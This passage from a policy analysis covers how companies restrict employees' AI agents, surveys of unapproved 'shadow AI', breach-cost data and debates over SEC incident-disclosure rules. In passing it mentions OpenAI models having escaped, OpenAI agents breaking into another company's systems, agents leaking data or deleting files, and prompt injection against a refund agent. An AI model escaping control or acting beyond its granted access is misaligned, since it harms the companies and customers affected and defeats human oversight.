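Late one night that month, Jason Grad, who runs a technology startup, warned his 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. He called it "unvetted and high-risk for our environment". A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Both accounts come from a WIRED article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The executive was speaking to one team in early 2026, so the rule may not have covered all of Meta and may have changed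 since. Meta did not give up agents altogether, because an agent there caused the internal data exposure of March 2026.

Governments and companies elsewhere had the same worries. Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* attributes the restrictions in those two countries to concerns about data, privacy and cyberattacks. Web browsers with built-in agents had raised similar concerns a little earlier, and in December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block them for the time being.

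Most of the later restrictions limit what agents can do without removing them. The US banks that reacted to OpenAI's escaped models took this approach, as did Amazon when it required peer review for access to live systems.

Some security advisers doubt that a ban on personal agents would work. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a French guide for security chiefs, warns that employees may adopt OpenClaw whether or not the security chief approves, and explains how to allow it more safely. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), which summarizes an October article in The Hacker News, describes how employees connect such agents to company systems. An employee can approve an agent's request for access to a cloud account, let it use passwords saved in a browser, or give it an access key. The agent then acts with the employee's permissions, and the IT department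 has no obvious place to register or control it.

### Four kinds of policy

A company worried about AI agents can ban them, or let employees choose from a published list of agents it has checked. It can supply an agent itself and limit what it may read and change. It can also let employees use whatever agents they like and monitor the results.

Nobody seems to have measured how these policies affect agent failures, but the likely direction is fairly clear.

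| Policy | Chance of an incident | Chance that the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Low if employees obey or software stops them, but unchanged for anyone who carries on | Low, because reporting a mistake means confessing to a violation |
| Approved list | Lower than with no rules, though an approved agent can still have too much access | Moderate, and better if the contract gives the company access to the supplier's logs |
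| Approved tool with limited permissions | Lowest for each user, because the agent can't take the most damaging actions | High, if the company keeps logs and someone reads them |
| Monitored open use | Highest, because more people use more tools | High on company systems, low on personal devices |

Company policies often combine several restrictions. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of how workers see privacy when they use ChatGPT, included questions about rules that limit it to certain departments, require training first, allow only documents below some level of confidentiality, or require users to remove personal details. Of the 224 participants, 121 worked for organizations with no policy.

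A hypothetical example shows why the last column matters. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's employees want to use an agent. Each employee who uses an unapproved agent has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak each year, and the retailer detects 20% of those leaks. With an approved agent that has narrow permissions, the chance falls to 0.25%, and the retailer detects 80% of the leaks.

If the retailer bans agents and 300 employees use them anyway, it can expect to have three leaks a year and learn of 0.6 of them. If it supplies an approved agent, and 900 employees use that while 100 keep using their own, it can expect to have 3.25 leaks a year and learn of two.

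The number of leaks is almost the same either way, but the retailer learns of more than three times as many with the approved agent. It can then warn the affected customers and fix the cause. But it also has more leaks to assess for disclosure, so its record may look worse to outsiders than that of a competitor with a ban. An executive who mainly wanted to avoid reporting bad news might therefore choose the ban.

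The result depends heavily on how many employees ignore the ban. If only 100 did, there would be one leak a year, and the ban would clearly be the safer policy.

### How many employees use unapproved tools

Surveys suggest that many employees use AI without their company's approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unapproved agents on company computers, cites the two largest of the three surveys below. The third is PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026).

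| Year | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31,000 people | Microsoft and LinkedIn | 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools |
| 2025 | 48,000 people worldwide | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies |
| 2026 | 1,250 office workers outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million | PagerDuty | 66% of those who had used AI for work had used a tool they believed was not allowed |

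The rows don't form a trend, because each survey measured something different. Employees who bring their own AI tools break no rule if their employer has no rule against it. Microsoft sells AI for the workplace, KPMG sells advice about it, and PagerDuty sells software for handling IT incidents, so all three benefit if companies worry about unmanaged AI. The surveys also covered AI use in general, and most of what they counted was probably chatbot use, so they are weak evidence of how many employees run agents.

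PagerDuty's survey is the most relevant to large public companies, although it doesn't separate them from private ones. At companies with at least 1,500 staff, 72% of the employees surveyed had used a forbidden tool, compared with 60% at smaller companies. Across all the companies, 34% had put customer data into public AI tools, and 31% had put in confidential company documents or strategies. Fewer employees had entered customer data at the larger companies (27%) than at the smaller ones (40%), so greater use of forbidden tools didn't necessarily mean more leaks.

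Many of these employees don't seem to respect the rules. In the same survey, 81% thought their company had different AI rules for leaders or applied the rules to them differently. Senior leaders were more willing than average to use AI without telling anyone rather than risk a refusal (46%, compared with 39% overall).

Employees also hide AI use that no rule forbids. In the survey sponsored by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and in the 2025 survey 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Some of them probably feared looking lazy or replaceable. A company that lifted its ban would still have to deal with this secrecy.

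### Breaches involving shadow AI

The most widely quoted figures on the harm from shadow AI come from IBM, which sponsors a yearly study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that interviews people at organizations that have had a data breach. In the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (IBM, 2025), which covered 600 such organizations, 20% reported a security incident involving shadow AI and another 11% weren't sure. In the next edition (IBM, 2026), which covered 602 organizations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, the share with a shadow AI incident rose to 43%.

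Every company in these samples had already had a breach, so 20% and 43% are the shares of breached companies, not of all companies, that had one through shadow AI. Each edition also uses a different sample. The increase may reflect more unapproved use, but companies may also have become better at noticing it or quicker to blame it. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that the sample isn't statistical, that the researchers estimated costs without financial records, and that IBM sells the kind of security products the findings favor.

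The 2025 report contains two estimates of the extra cost. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach than those with little or none. This second estimate compares organizations rather than breaches, and those with a lot of shadow AI may have poor security in other ways too. In the 2026 edition, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

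Even the larger estimate of the extra cost, $670,000, is less than 0.01% of the value of the $10 billion retailer. A typical shadow AI breach therefore gives shareholders of a big public company almost no reason to demand a ban, although the average could include a few very expensive cases. Reputation may matter more than it used to, since 35% of the shadow AI incidents in the 2026 study damaged the organization's reputation, up from 23% a year earlier.

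Companies' own security teams and tools detected 57% of the shadow AI breaches in the 2025 study. Outsiders revealed the rest, including the attacker in 12% of cases. The study can't include breaches that nobody noticed, so the true detection rate must be lower. Only 37% of the organizations had an AI governance policy, and only 34% of those regularly checked for unapproved AI, or about one in eight of the whole sample. A year later, the share with a policy had fallen to 32%.

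### Whether bans push use out of sight

Critics of bans argue that employees will keep using AI and simply stop mentioning it. Some interviews support this.

In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), researchers interviewed blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers had banned generative AI. Some of these eight admitted using it secretly. They were reluctant to give up the extra productivity, which matters more to people who must otherwise work around inaccessible software. One participant with some supervisory duties had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use of AI and expected to keep doing so.

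A larger test came in Italy, where the data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline for most of April 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian software developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards, so the ban did stop some people at first. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and returned to normal when it ended. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers' output recovered quickly and that more Italians used Tor bridges, which help people get around internet blocks, from the first working day of the ban.

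Scientists seem to get around national restrictions too. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in research papers and found more of them in countries where the tool is prohibited. The prohibition clearly didn't prevent use, but it probably didn't cause the difference, since researchers in those countries may have more use for help with written English.

An employer, unlike a government, can dismiss people for using a VPN. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) reports an earlier survey of 18,000 Danish workers, in which those who saw the potential of ChatGPT were often hindered by their employer's restrictions or by a perceived need for training. Among the PagerDuty respondents who had used forbidden tools, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. That seems surprisingly high, but if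 it is even roughly right, employers know about much of this use.

Supporters of approved tools reply that employees won't need to break the rules if the company gives them a good tool, and this should be true for some of them. In a survey by the software company Software AG, reported in The Star's *Employees are sneaking AI into work, even if they’re not supposed to* (2025), half of knowledge workers used personal AI tools. An approved tool would probably satisfy those who did so because their employer offered nothing, but it might not satisfy those who preferred to choose their own. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of company-approved tools.

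Approved tools also increase total AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard found that when employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided a tool or training, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% did so daily. When employers encouraged chatbots and provided both a tool and training, those figures were 93% and 28%. The employers may have differed in other ways, so their policies may not explain the whole gap. But if daily use does quadruple, the approved tool must lead to a quarter as many incidents per daily user to keep the total the same.

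A company can also block websites on its network and stop employees from installing software on its laptops, but half of PagerDuty's respondents had used personal devices to complete work tasks with AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) adds that some unapproved use happens through AI features inside software the company already has, which a list of blocked websites would miss.

Blocks should work better against agents than against chatbots. An employee can retype a paragraph into a chatbot on a phone without company software detecting it. An agent that updates the customer database has to log in to it, so the company can refuse connections from unknown applications, make logins expire quickly, or stop any one account from downloading thousands of records. These measures don't depend on employees' honesty, but they are weaker against an agent that works through the employee's own browser,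 because its actions can look much like the employee's.

### Other reasons to restrict AI

Companies would have good reasons to restrict these tools even if they didn't have to report to investors, most obviously to protect trade secrets. Samsung's source code would have been just as valuable to competitors if the press had never heard about the leak. Courts also generally protect a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a rule against pasting code into public chatbots can help a company in a later lawsuit.

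Privacy law is another reason for restrictions. A European company that lets employees put customer records into a public chatbot may break data protection law even if nobody outside the company sees the records. The organization paid a regulatory fine in about one in five of the shadow AI incidents in IBM's 2026 study. Law firms, consultancies and parts suppliers also often sign contracts promising to keep their clients' information confidential, and an employee who gives that information to an unapproved agent may breach the contract. The client can then sue or leave, even if the public never finds out.

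Some tools are also too unreliable for the work. Grad complained that nobody had vetted OpenClaw, and an agent that deletes the wrong files causes trouble even if it leaks no data.

Concerns about privacy and confidentiality overlap with concerns about reputation, since a privacy fine or a lost client can become news, but they would probably lead a company to restrict different tools first. A company that mainly feared public embarrassment would start with the AI that talks to customers. The bans of 2023 fit a concern about confidentiality better than a fear of publicity. They were mostly about employees sending internal information to outside suppliers, and companies relaxed them once they had tools that kept the information under their control.

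### Listed and private companies

Comparing public companies with private ones of the same size and industry would help separate these explanations. Both have trade secrets, customer data and contracts to protect, but only public companies have disclosure duties to investors. If those duties lead companies to restrict agents, public companies should restrict them more than private ones do.

No published study seems to compare AI restrictions and unapproved use at listed and unlisted companies. PagerDuty breaks down its results by company size and IBM by industry and country, but neither separates listed from unlisted companies. Humlum and Vestergaard found that "private" firms were 4.1 percentage points more likely to encourage chatbot use, but "private" there appears to mean outside the public sector, which would include listed companies.

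Without such a comparison, a ban at a public company is weak evidence that disclosure rules caused it. The few available cases don't suggest much difference. Grad's startup has 20 employees and no duty to file with the SEC, yet he reacted to OpenClaw much as the executive at Meta did. Samsung, which imposed the best-known ban, doesn't file with the SEC either, although it has disclosure duties in South Korea.

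The Danish data also suggest that a company's policy is hard to predict from its characteristics. A firm's age, size, productivity and sector together explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement between workers in the same occupation. Occupation mattered more, but similar firms still often chose very different policies for similar workers. Whether a firm is listed could still matter, since the study didn't test it. Policies on agents may also follow a different pattern from policies on chatbots.

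The timing of the restrictions is also hard to attribute to disclosure rules. Samsung, Apple, Amazon and the banks restricted employees' use of AI between January and May 2023. The SEC adopted its incident-reporting rule that July, and most large companies began warning investors about AI only in the next two years. Older disclosure rules already applied in 2023, and company lawyers may have had them in mind. But if warning investors about AI made companies more likely to ban it, bans should have become more common as the warnings spread. Instead, large employers such as JPMorgan were moving from bans to approved tools during those years.

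## Whether mandatory disclosure changes company conduct

No published study compares how public and private companies restrict AI agents. Economists have compared mines owned by public and private companies, because since 2010 US law has required only public owners to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The results are probably the best evidence that a disclosure rule can change a company's conduct as well as its reporting.

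### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later Congress put a section on mine safety into the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. A mine owner that files reports with the SEC must disclose, for each of its US mines, the serious violations that federal inspectors found, the penalties the government proposed and the number of deaths. If inspectors find an imminent danger and order miners out, the owner must file a Form 8-K within four business days. This requirement is Item 1.04 of the form, right before the cybersecurity item, and it applies whether or not the order is material to investors.

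The mine safety agency already published these records on its website, so the law only put them where investors would see them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC filers with other mines before and after the change. At the SEC filers' mines, citations for violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labor productivity fell by about 0.9%, which is consistent with miners spending more time on safety.

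Citations, which inspectors write, fell by a similar amount to injuries, which mines report themselves, so the fall in injuries probably wasn't just owners hiding them. A bigger worry is that Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, so other listed owners may have had reasons to improve that were unrelated to the new reports. Christensen and colleagues found evidence that the extra publicity mattered and that pressure from the stock market may have contributed. Executives also had to certify reports that now contained the safety numbers, which may have led some of them to read those numbers for the first time.

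The effect is useful but modest. A 13% improvement would reduce the refund agent's bad decisions at the retailer from 7,300 a year to about 6,350.

### Breach notices and cyber warnings

State laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked had a smaller measured effect. California's law took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses this staggered timing to compare identity theft reports across states from 2002 to 2009. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

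Some of that reduction probably came from customers freezing their credit or watching their bank accounts once they knew about a leak. Changes in companies' security may therefore have reduced identity theft by less than 6.1%. On the other hand, people who receive a notice may be more likely to report identity theft, which would hide some of the laws' benefit.

Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that companies' general warnings about cyber risk predicted later incidents less well after the SEC's 2011 guidance encouraged all companies to issue them.

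More disclosure can make warnings less informative. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies each have a 10% chance of a breach next year, and the other 800 each have a 2% chance. At first, 160 of the risky companies and 80 of the safer ones include a warning. On average, 7.3% of the companies with a warning will have a breach, compared with 2.4% of those without one. New guidance then raises the number of companies that warn to 190 of the risky ones and 720 of the safer ones. The expected breach rates become 3.7% for companies with a warning and 2.9% for those without, although no company's security has changed.

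### What a useful disclosure contains

| | Mine safety records | Breach notices | AI risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Violations, proposed penalties and deaths at each mine | What kind of personal data leaked | What could go wrong |
| Who establishes the facts | Mostly federal inspectors | The company | The company |
| Trigger | None, since the company must report every period | A leak of certain personal data | The company's judgment that the risk is material |
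| Who can act on it | Investors, regulators, miners | The people affected, regulators | Mostly investors |

Investors can compare two mine owners by counting their violations, but they can't distinguish between two retailers that both warn that their AI agents "may make errors", even if one checks every payment and the other checks none. A rule modeled on the mine records would require each company to report how many of its agents can move money without a person's approval, and how many errors above a fixed sum those agents made that year.

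It would be hard to get reliable error counts for AI agents that handle refunds. Federal law requires at least four full inspections a year of every underground mine, but nobody inspects these agents. A company that counts its own agents' errors can report fewer of them by checking fewer refunds.

Disclosure also changes conduct only if its readers can penalize the company for bad results. Investors can sell their shares, but most agent failures are too small to make them do so. Customers who were wrongly denied a refund may care a great deal but never read the company's 10-K.

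Even a disclosure that seems to meet these conditions may do little. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display to customers. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalyzed the data and traced the fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions in Southern California before the grades began. It found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness. The mine result hasn't faced a comparable challenge, but it comes from one study of one industry.

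### How disclosure can backfire

A duty to disclose can make a company investigate its failures less thoroughly. Lawyers often direct the response to a data breach because this can keep the findings confidential if somebody sues. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who do this work and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report or to leave out their recommendations. The company's engineers may then never get a clear account of what to fix, which they would need to correct an AI agent's permissions. The SEC's rules are only partly to blame, because much of the lawyers' caution comes from fear of customers' lawsuits.

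SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and investment banks, says something similar happens before lawyers get involved. Its *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* argues that employees may hesitate to discuss cyber risks at work because the SEC could later treat their messages as evidence about materiality. SIFMA wants the rule repealed, but the worry is plausible, since an engineer who writes "this is a disaster" about an agent that is leaking data makes the disclosure committee's job harder.

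A company can also comply by judging fewer incidents to be material. If 40 people each trick the refund agent into releasing some customer records, the retailer has a reason to count 40 small incidents instead of one large one, even though the rule treats related incidents as one. Without a written report, outsiders will find it hard to challenge that count later.

#### Uber's 2016 breach

At worst, a company conceals the incident, as Uber did. In late 2016 two hackers downloaded data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers, and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. It also had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Uber told neither the people affected nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was already investigating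 an earlier breach at the company. It announced the 2016 breach in November 2017, after a new chief executive had taken over.

Uber was private at the time, so the duties it evaded came from state breach laws and the FTC's investigation, not from the SEC. The state laws reduce identity theft, but they also gave Uber a reason to disguise the hack as a bug report. Its secrecy hurt others too, as the hackers soon broke into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to extort money from it.

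Supporters of disclosure reply that the law punishes concealing a failure more severely than the failure itself. Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. He received three years of probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

How well mandatory disclosure works depends on how likely concealed attacks are to be discovered. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, estimated that share prices fell by 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed and by 3.6% for attacks that companies withheld and others later revealed. If both figures applied to the same attack at the $10 billion retailer, disclosure would cost shareholders $70 million and failed concealment $360 million. Concealment would then cost shareholders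 less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19%. But companies probably withhold their worst attacks, so part of the larger fall reflects the attack itself rather than the secrecy. The added penalty for concealment is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, which makes concealment tempting even at a higher chance of discovery.

Personal liability gives executives more reason to comply, because an executive who risks a conviction has more to lose than the shareholders do. The SEC also gives employees a reason to report violations by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million.

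These deterrents are probably weaker for an agent's ordinary mistakes than for hacks. When an agent issues a batch of wrong refunds, there is no attacker who might publicize it, and a company that never checks its agent doesn't know of any mistakes to conceal. Liability deters executives from lying about failures they know of, but it can also make them reluctant to look for failures.

### The gap left by private companies

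Public companies' disclosure duties also don't apply to private companies, and Congress made staying private easier in 2012. According to Strauss and colleagues, the JOBS Act requires a growing company to register with the SEC once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who don't count as wealthy or expert investors. The previous limit was 500 shareholders of any kind. Employees paid in stock no longer count, and a fund that pools money from 300 people can count as a single shareholder.

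Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes, mainly so that disclosure rules cover AI developers. When they wrote in October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic has since listed its shares, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), so existing law now requires it to report to investors.

Restoring the old limit on shareholder numbers would do less about companies that merely use agents. Many large private retailers, hospital chains and logistics firms each belong to a single family or investment fund, so no plausible limit would make the disclosure rules apply to them. If disclosure rules did make public companies much more careful, some of the riskiest uses of agents might move to private competitors, just as a listed mining company could sell its most dangerous mine to a private owner.

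### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues also propose a new Form 8-K item for material AI incidents, modeled on Item 1.05, and a standing 10-K section on a company's AI strategy, governance, risks and dependence on suppliers. They want the SEC to define a material AI incident. Their examples include systematic model failures, major outages, loss of access to an essential supplier's model, and errors that force a company to compensate many customers.

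This would require companies to report mistakes as quickly as hacks. For example, a mid-sized company whose agent paid $20 million of invoices twice would have to report the error as quickly as a theft. The last example on the list would also cover an agent that wrongly refused thousands of refunds, if the company had to correct the refusals and the cost was material.

But the proposal keeps the materiality test, so very large companies could still leave most failures undisclosed. Most publicly known incidents missing from filings involved a few giants such as Alphabet and Meta, and few of those incidents would have been material.

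Companies could also dispute whether AI caused an incident. Amazon blamed the outage involving its Kiro coding tool on a user's access settings. Agent failures are usually harder to identify than hacked databases because they tend to involve a bad permission, an overworked reviewer and a confusing instruction, any of which a company could name as the cause.

Strauss and colleagues think the cybersecurity rule has worked, "in combination with strong SEC enforcement". They say companies now report incidents faster and in ways that are easier to compare, and appear to devote more resources to security. However, enforcement has weakened since 2024, and all companies together make only about one filing a month under the mandatory item. SEC chairman Paul Atkins has rejected disclosure rules for particular technologies, so the current SEC is very unlikely to adopt a disclosure item for AI.

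#### A national database

A national database of AI incidents could include failures that don't matter to investors or that happen at private companies. The Secure AI Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in 2024 but Congress didn't pass, would have created a public database for voluntary reports of security and safety incidents.

An incident database that names companies adds to the pressure on them, but few will volunteer reports. Hiding their names gives them less to lose by being candid but removes that pressure. To encourage candor in US aviation, NASA collects reports of errors and near misses from pilots and others, removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires developers to report critical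 safety incidents to a state office, which publishes only anonymized summaries.

A confidential database might well make agents safer, because a retailer could learn from a prompt injection at another company before suffering one itself. The improvement would come from better information rather than fear of publicity. A mandatory version would also need a reporting threshold, because the refund agent alone would otherwise generate 20 reports a day.

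### The campaign to rescind Item 1.05

In the most organized effort on incident reporting, SIFMA, the American Bankers Association and three other banking groups asked the SEC in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident* (2025) argues that the rule forces companies to announce attacks they are still fighting and gives investors little useful information. In April 2026 the same groups also asked the SEC to abolish Item 106, the annual description of cybersecurity.

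The industry groups object mainly to the timing of disclosure. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) notes that financial institutions already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, which let the government quietly warn other potential victims. A public filing within four business days leaves less time for those warnings. It also commits the company to statements about an attack it doesn't yet understand, and shareholders' lawyers or insurers may later use those statements against it. Companies can ask the Attorney General for a delay, but the groups say that asking requires detailed information when staff are busiest, and that the exception is far narrower than those in most state breach laws.

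Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (July 2025), co-signed by three other organizations, says the claim that disclosure is premature has no factual support. It cites an IBM estimate that companies take an average of 258 days to contain a breach, so a company that could wait until containment might not tell investors for most of a year. The letter also notes that investigations of well-known attacks, such as those on SolarWinds and Change Healthcare, continued after the attacks became public.

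Consumer Reports and SIFMA draw opposite conclusions from the drop in Item 1.05 filings. Consumer Reports counts 17 in the rule's first six months and only nine after the SEC's staff explained that the item was for material incidents, which it sees as confusion clearing up. SIFMA says Item 1.05 filings more than halved in 2025 while voluntary filings surged, and concludes that companies don't need a mandatory item. The drop suggests that companies have learned the difference between mandatory and voluntary filings. But it doesn't show that they would report their worst incidents voluntarily, because they are still required to report those.

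A more troubling argument against disclosure rules is that they help attackers extort companies. In November 2023 a ransomware gang called AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, hadn't disclosed the attack. The petition cites this case, although most companies didn't have to comply with Item 1.05 until a month later. Consumer Reports replies that a threat to reveal an attack is worthless if the company must reveal it anyway. But a victim might pay before it has decided whether the attack is material. Erez Liebermann, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told American Banker that attackers have explicitly mentioned the SEC's requirements in negotiations. Attackers also learn from a filing that the damage is serious enough to be worth a larger ransom.

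The banks' newest argument, which American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* attributes to one of their groups, is that attackers can now use AI to turn a public disclosure into a working attack. Anjelica Dortch, who works for another of the groups, imagines automated systems that watch SEC filings and scan any bank that reports an attack. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports mandatory reporting, replies that calling a filing a roadmap "is a stretch", because companies don't have to say which flaw the attackers used.

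Dalton seems right that a filing doesn't give attackers a roadmap. The article supports this view with two assessments of AI-assisted hacking from 2024 and early 2025, which are too old to be reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. But a filing that names no flaw helps a capable attacker little more than an incapable one. A weaker form of Dortch's point still holds, since a filing does reveal which companies are distracted.

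#### What the banks say about conduct

In its April letter, SIFMA says that companies' descriptions under Item 106 have become very similar, perhaps because companies are adopting internal processes to fit the item and copying each other's wording. This claim matters more for AI agents than anything the letter says about ransomware. It implies that opponents of the rule think it has changed how companies manage security. They consider the change harmful because a process that suits the form may not suit the company, and a uniform industry is easier to attack.

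Consumer Reports also thinks the rule changes conduct, but for the better, by pushing companies to prepare response plans. Neither Consumer Reports nor the rule's critics have measured the effect. Companies may have copied only the wording, in which case both sides are wrong. Still, since both sides agree that the rule affects what companies do, it probably does to some extent, and the mine study suggests that the result need not be bad.

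If the SEC keeps Item 106, SIFMA wants a narrower definition of a cybersecurity incident, borrowed from banking regulation. It would require actual harm and serious disruption to operations, and would cover only systems within the company's control. An agent with a valid login that wiped a company's main database would fit the banking definition more easily than the current one, because the banking definition doesn't contain the word "unauthorized". A prompt injection that leaked millions of customer records without interrupting any service might not qualify. A leak from a supplier's agent would often not qualify either.

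If Item 1.05 were abolished, companies would have no fixed deadline for telling US investors about a serious agent failure of any kind. Banks would still have to notify their supervisors in confidence, but a retailer has no such supervisor and could either disclose the failure voluntarily or wait for its next regular report. Anyone whose data had leaked would depend on state breach laws for notice.

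### The SEC's 2026 proposals

In 2026, the SEC proposed several changes that would reduce what companies must publish. None of the three proposals most relevant to AI agents appears to have become final by early December.

| Proposal | What it would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Optional half-yearly reports, May 2026 | Two of the four regular reports a year, with their certifications | Form 8-K, and any results a company publishes voluntarily |
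| Lighter rules for more companies, May 2026 | Mandatory risk factors at many smaller companies | The ban on misleading statements, and Item 1.05 |
| No federal shareholder-proposal rule, September 2026 | Investors' cheapest way to force a vote on AI | Votes on directors, private meetings and state law |

#### Half-yearly reports

A company that chose to report twice a year could take much longer to disclose an agent's mistake, unless the mistake was a cybersecurity incident. Suppose that on 1 July an agent pays $20 million of invoices twice. A large company now has to publish its third-quarter report by about 9 November. Under the proposal, its next regular report could be the 10-K, due around 1 March, eight months after the error. Executives would also certify their disclosure controls twice a year instead of four times, so staff would face fewer deadlines that force them to ask what has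 gone wrong.

Investors have objected strongly to the SEC's proposal to let companies report semiannually instead of quarterly. In a letter published by Americans for Financial Reform, *AFREF and Allies Oppose SEC's Proposal to Allow Companies to Report Semiannually* (2026), 24 investors, unions and public interest groups argue that the change would raise investors' costs without persuading more companies to go public. Associations of investment advisers and analysts also fear wider gaps in information, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). Companies might keep publishing quarterly figures if investors insist. It is uncertain how many would report less often, according to *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* by the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources.

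#### Risk factors at smaller companies

On 19 May the SEC proposed simplifying the categories that decide how much a company must disclose and letting many more companies use the lighter requirements, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Disclosure Reform*. The smallest companies, mostly those with less than $250 million in publicly held shares, can already omit risk factors from their 10-K. The proposal would extend that option to a much larger group.

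Losing most of these sentences would matter little to investors, since so many AI warnings are generic. But the change affects the companies where one agent's failure is most likely to be material and whose share prices seem to fall furthest after an incident. It would also make the law against half-truths less effective, because under the *Macquarie* ruling investors have little to sue over if a company writes nothing about its agents.

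#### Shareholder proposals

Rule 14a-8 requires a public company to put qualifying shareholders' proposals on its annual meeting ballot at its own expense. On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing the rule. *SEC eyes repeal of rule allowing shareholder proposals* (Volkova, 2026) reports that the agency argues the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and intrudes on state law, while shareholder advocates say repeal could reduce transparency. SEC staff had already paused their usual review of disputes over which proposals companies may exclude. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* attributes the pause to a lack of resources and reports that staff still received about 160 requests from companies.

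Investors have used the rule to ask companies about AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. Both proposals failed, and they would not have been binding even if they had passed, but that much support still gives a board a reason to answer.

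These proposals were mostly about jobs and ethics, and none covered what an agent could do with a payment system. But the rule is the only pressure discussed here that lets investors choose what to ask a company. A fund could use it to ask the retailer how many of its agents can send money without approval, the kind of specific fact that made the mine records useful. Without the rule, the fund could pay to solicit votes itself, which is expensive, or vote against directors, which shows them that it is unhappy but not why.

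#### Items 1.05 and 106

The SEC doesn't seem to have proposed changing Item 1.05 or Item 106 yet. Atkins invited comments on all of Regulation S-K in January, which is why the banking groups wrote in April. The November proposal deals with executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reminds companies that existing disclosure requirements remain in effect.

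Both items still look vulnerable to repeal. Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the cybersecurity rule in 2023 and now belongs to the majority. The SEC would have to publish a proposal and take comments before repealing either item, so companies will probably have to follow both for at least part of 2027.
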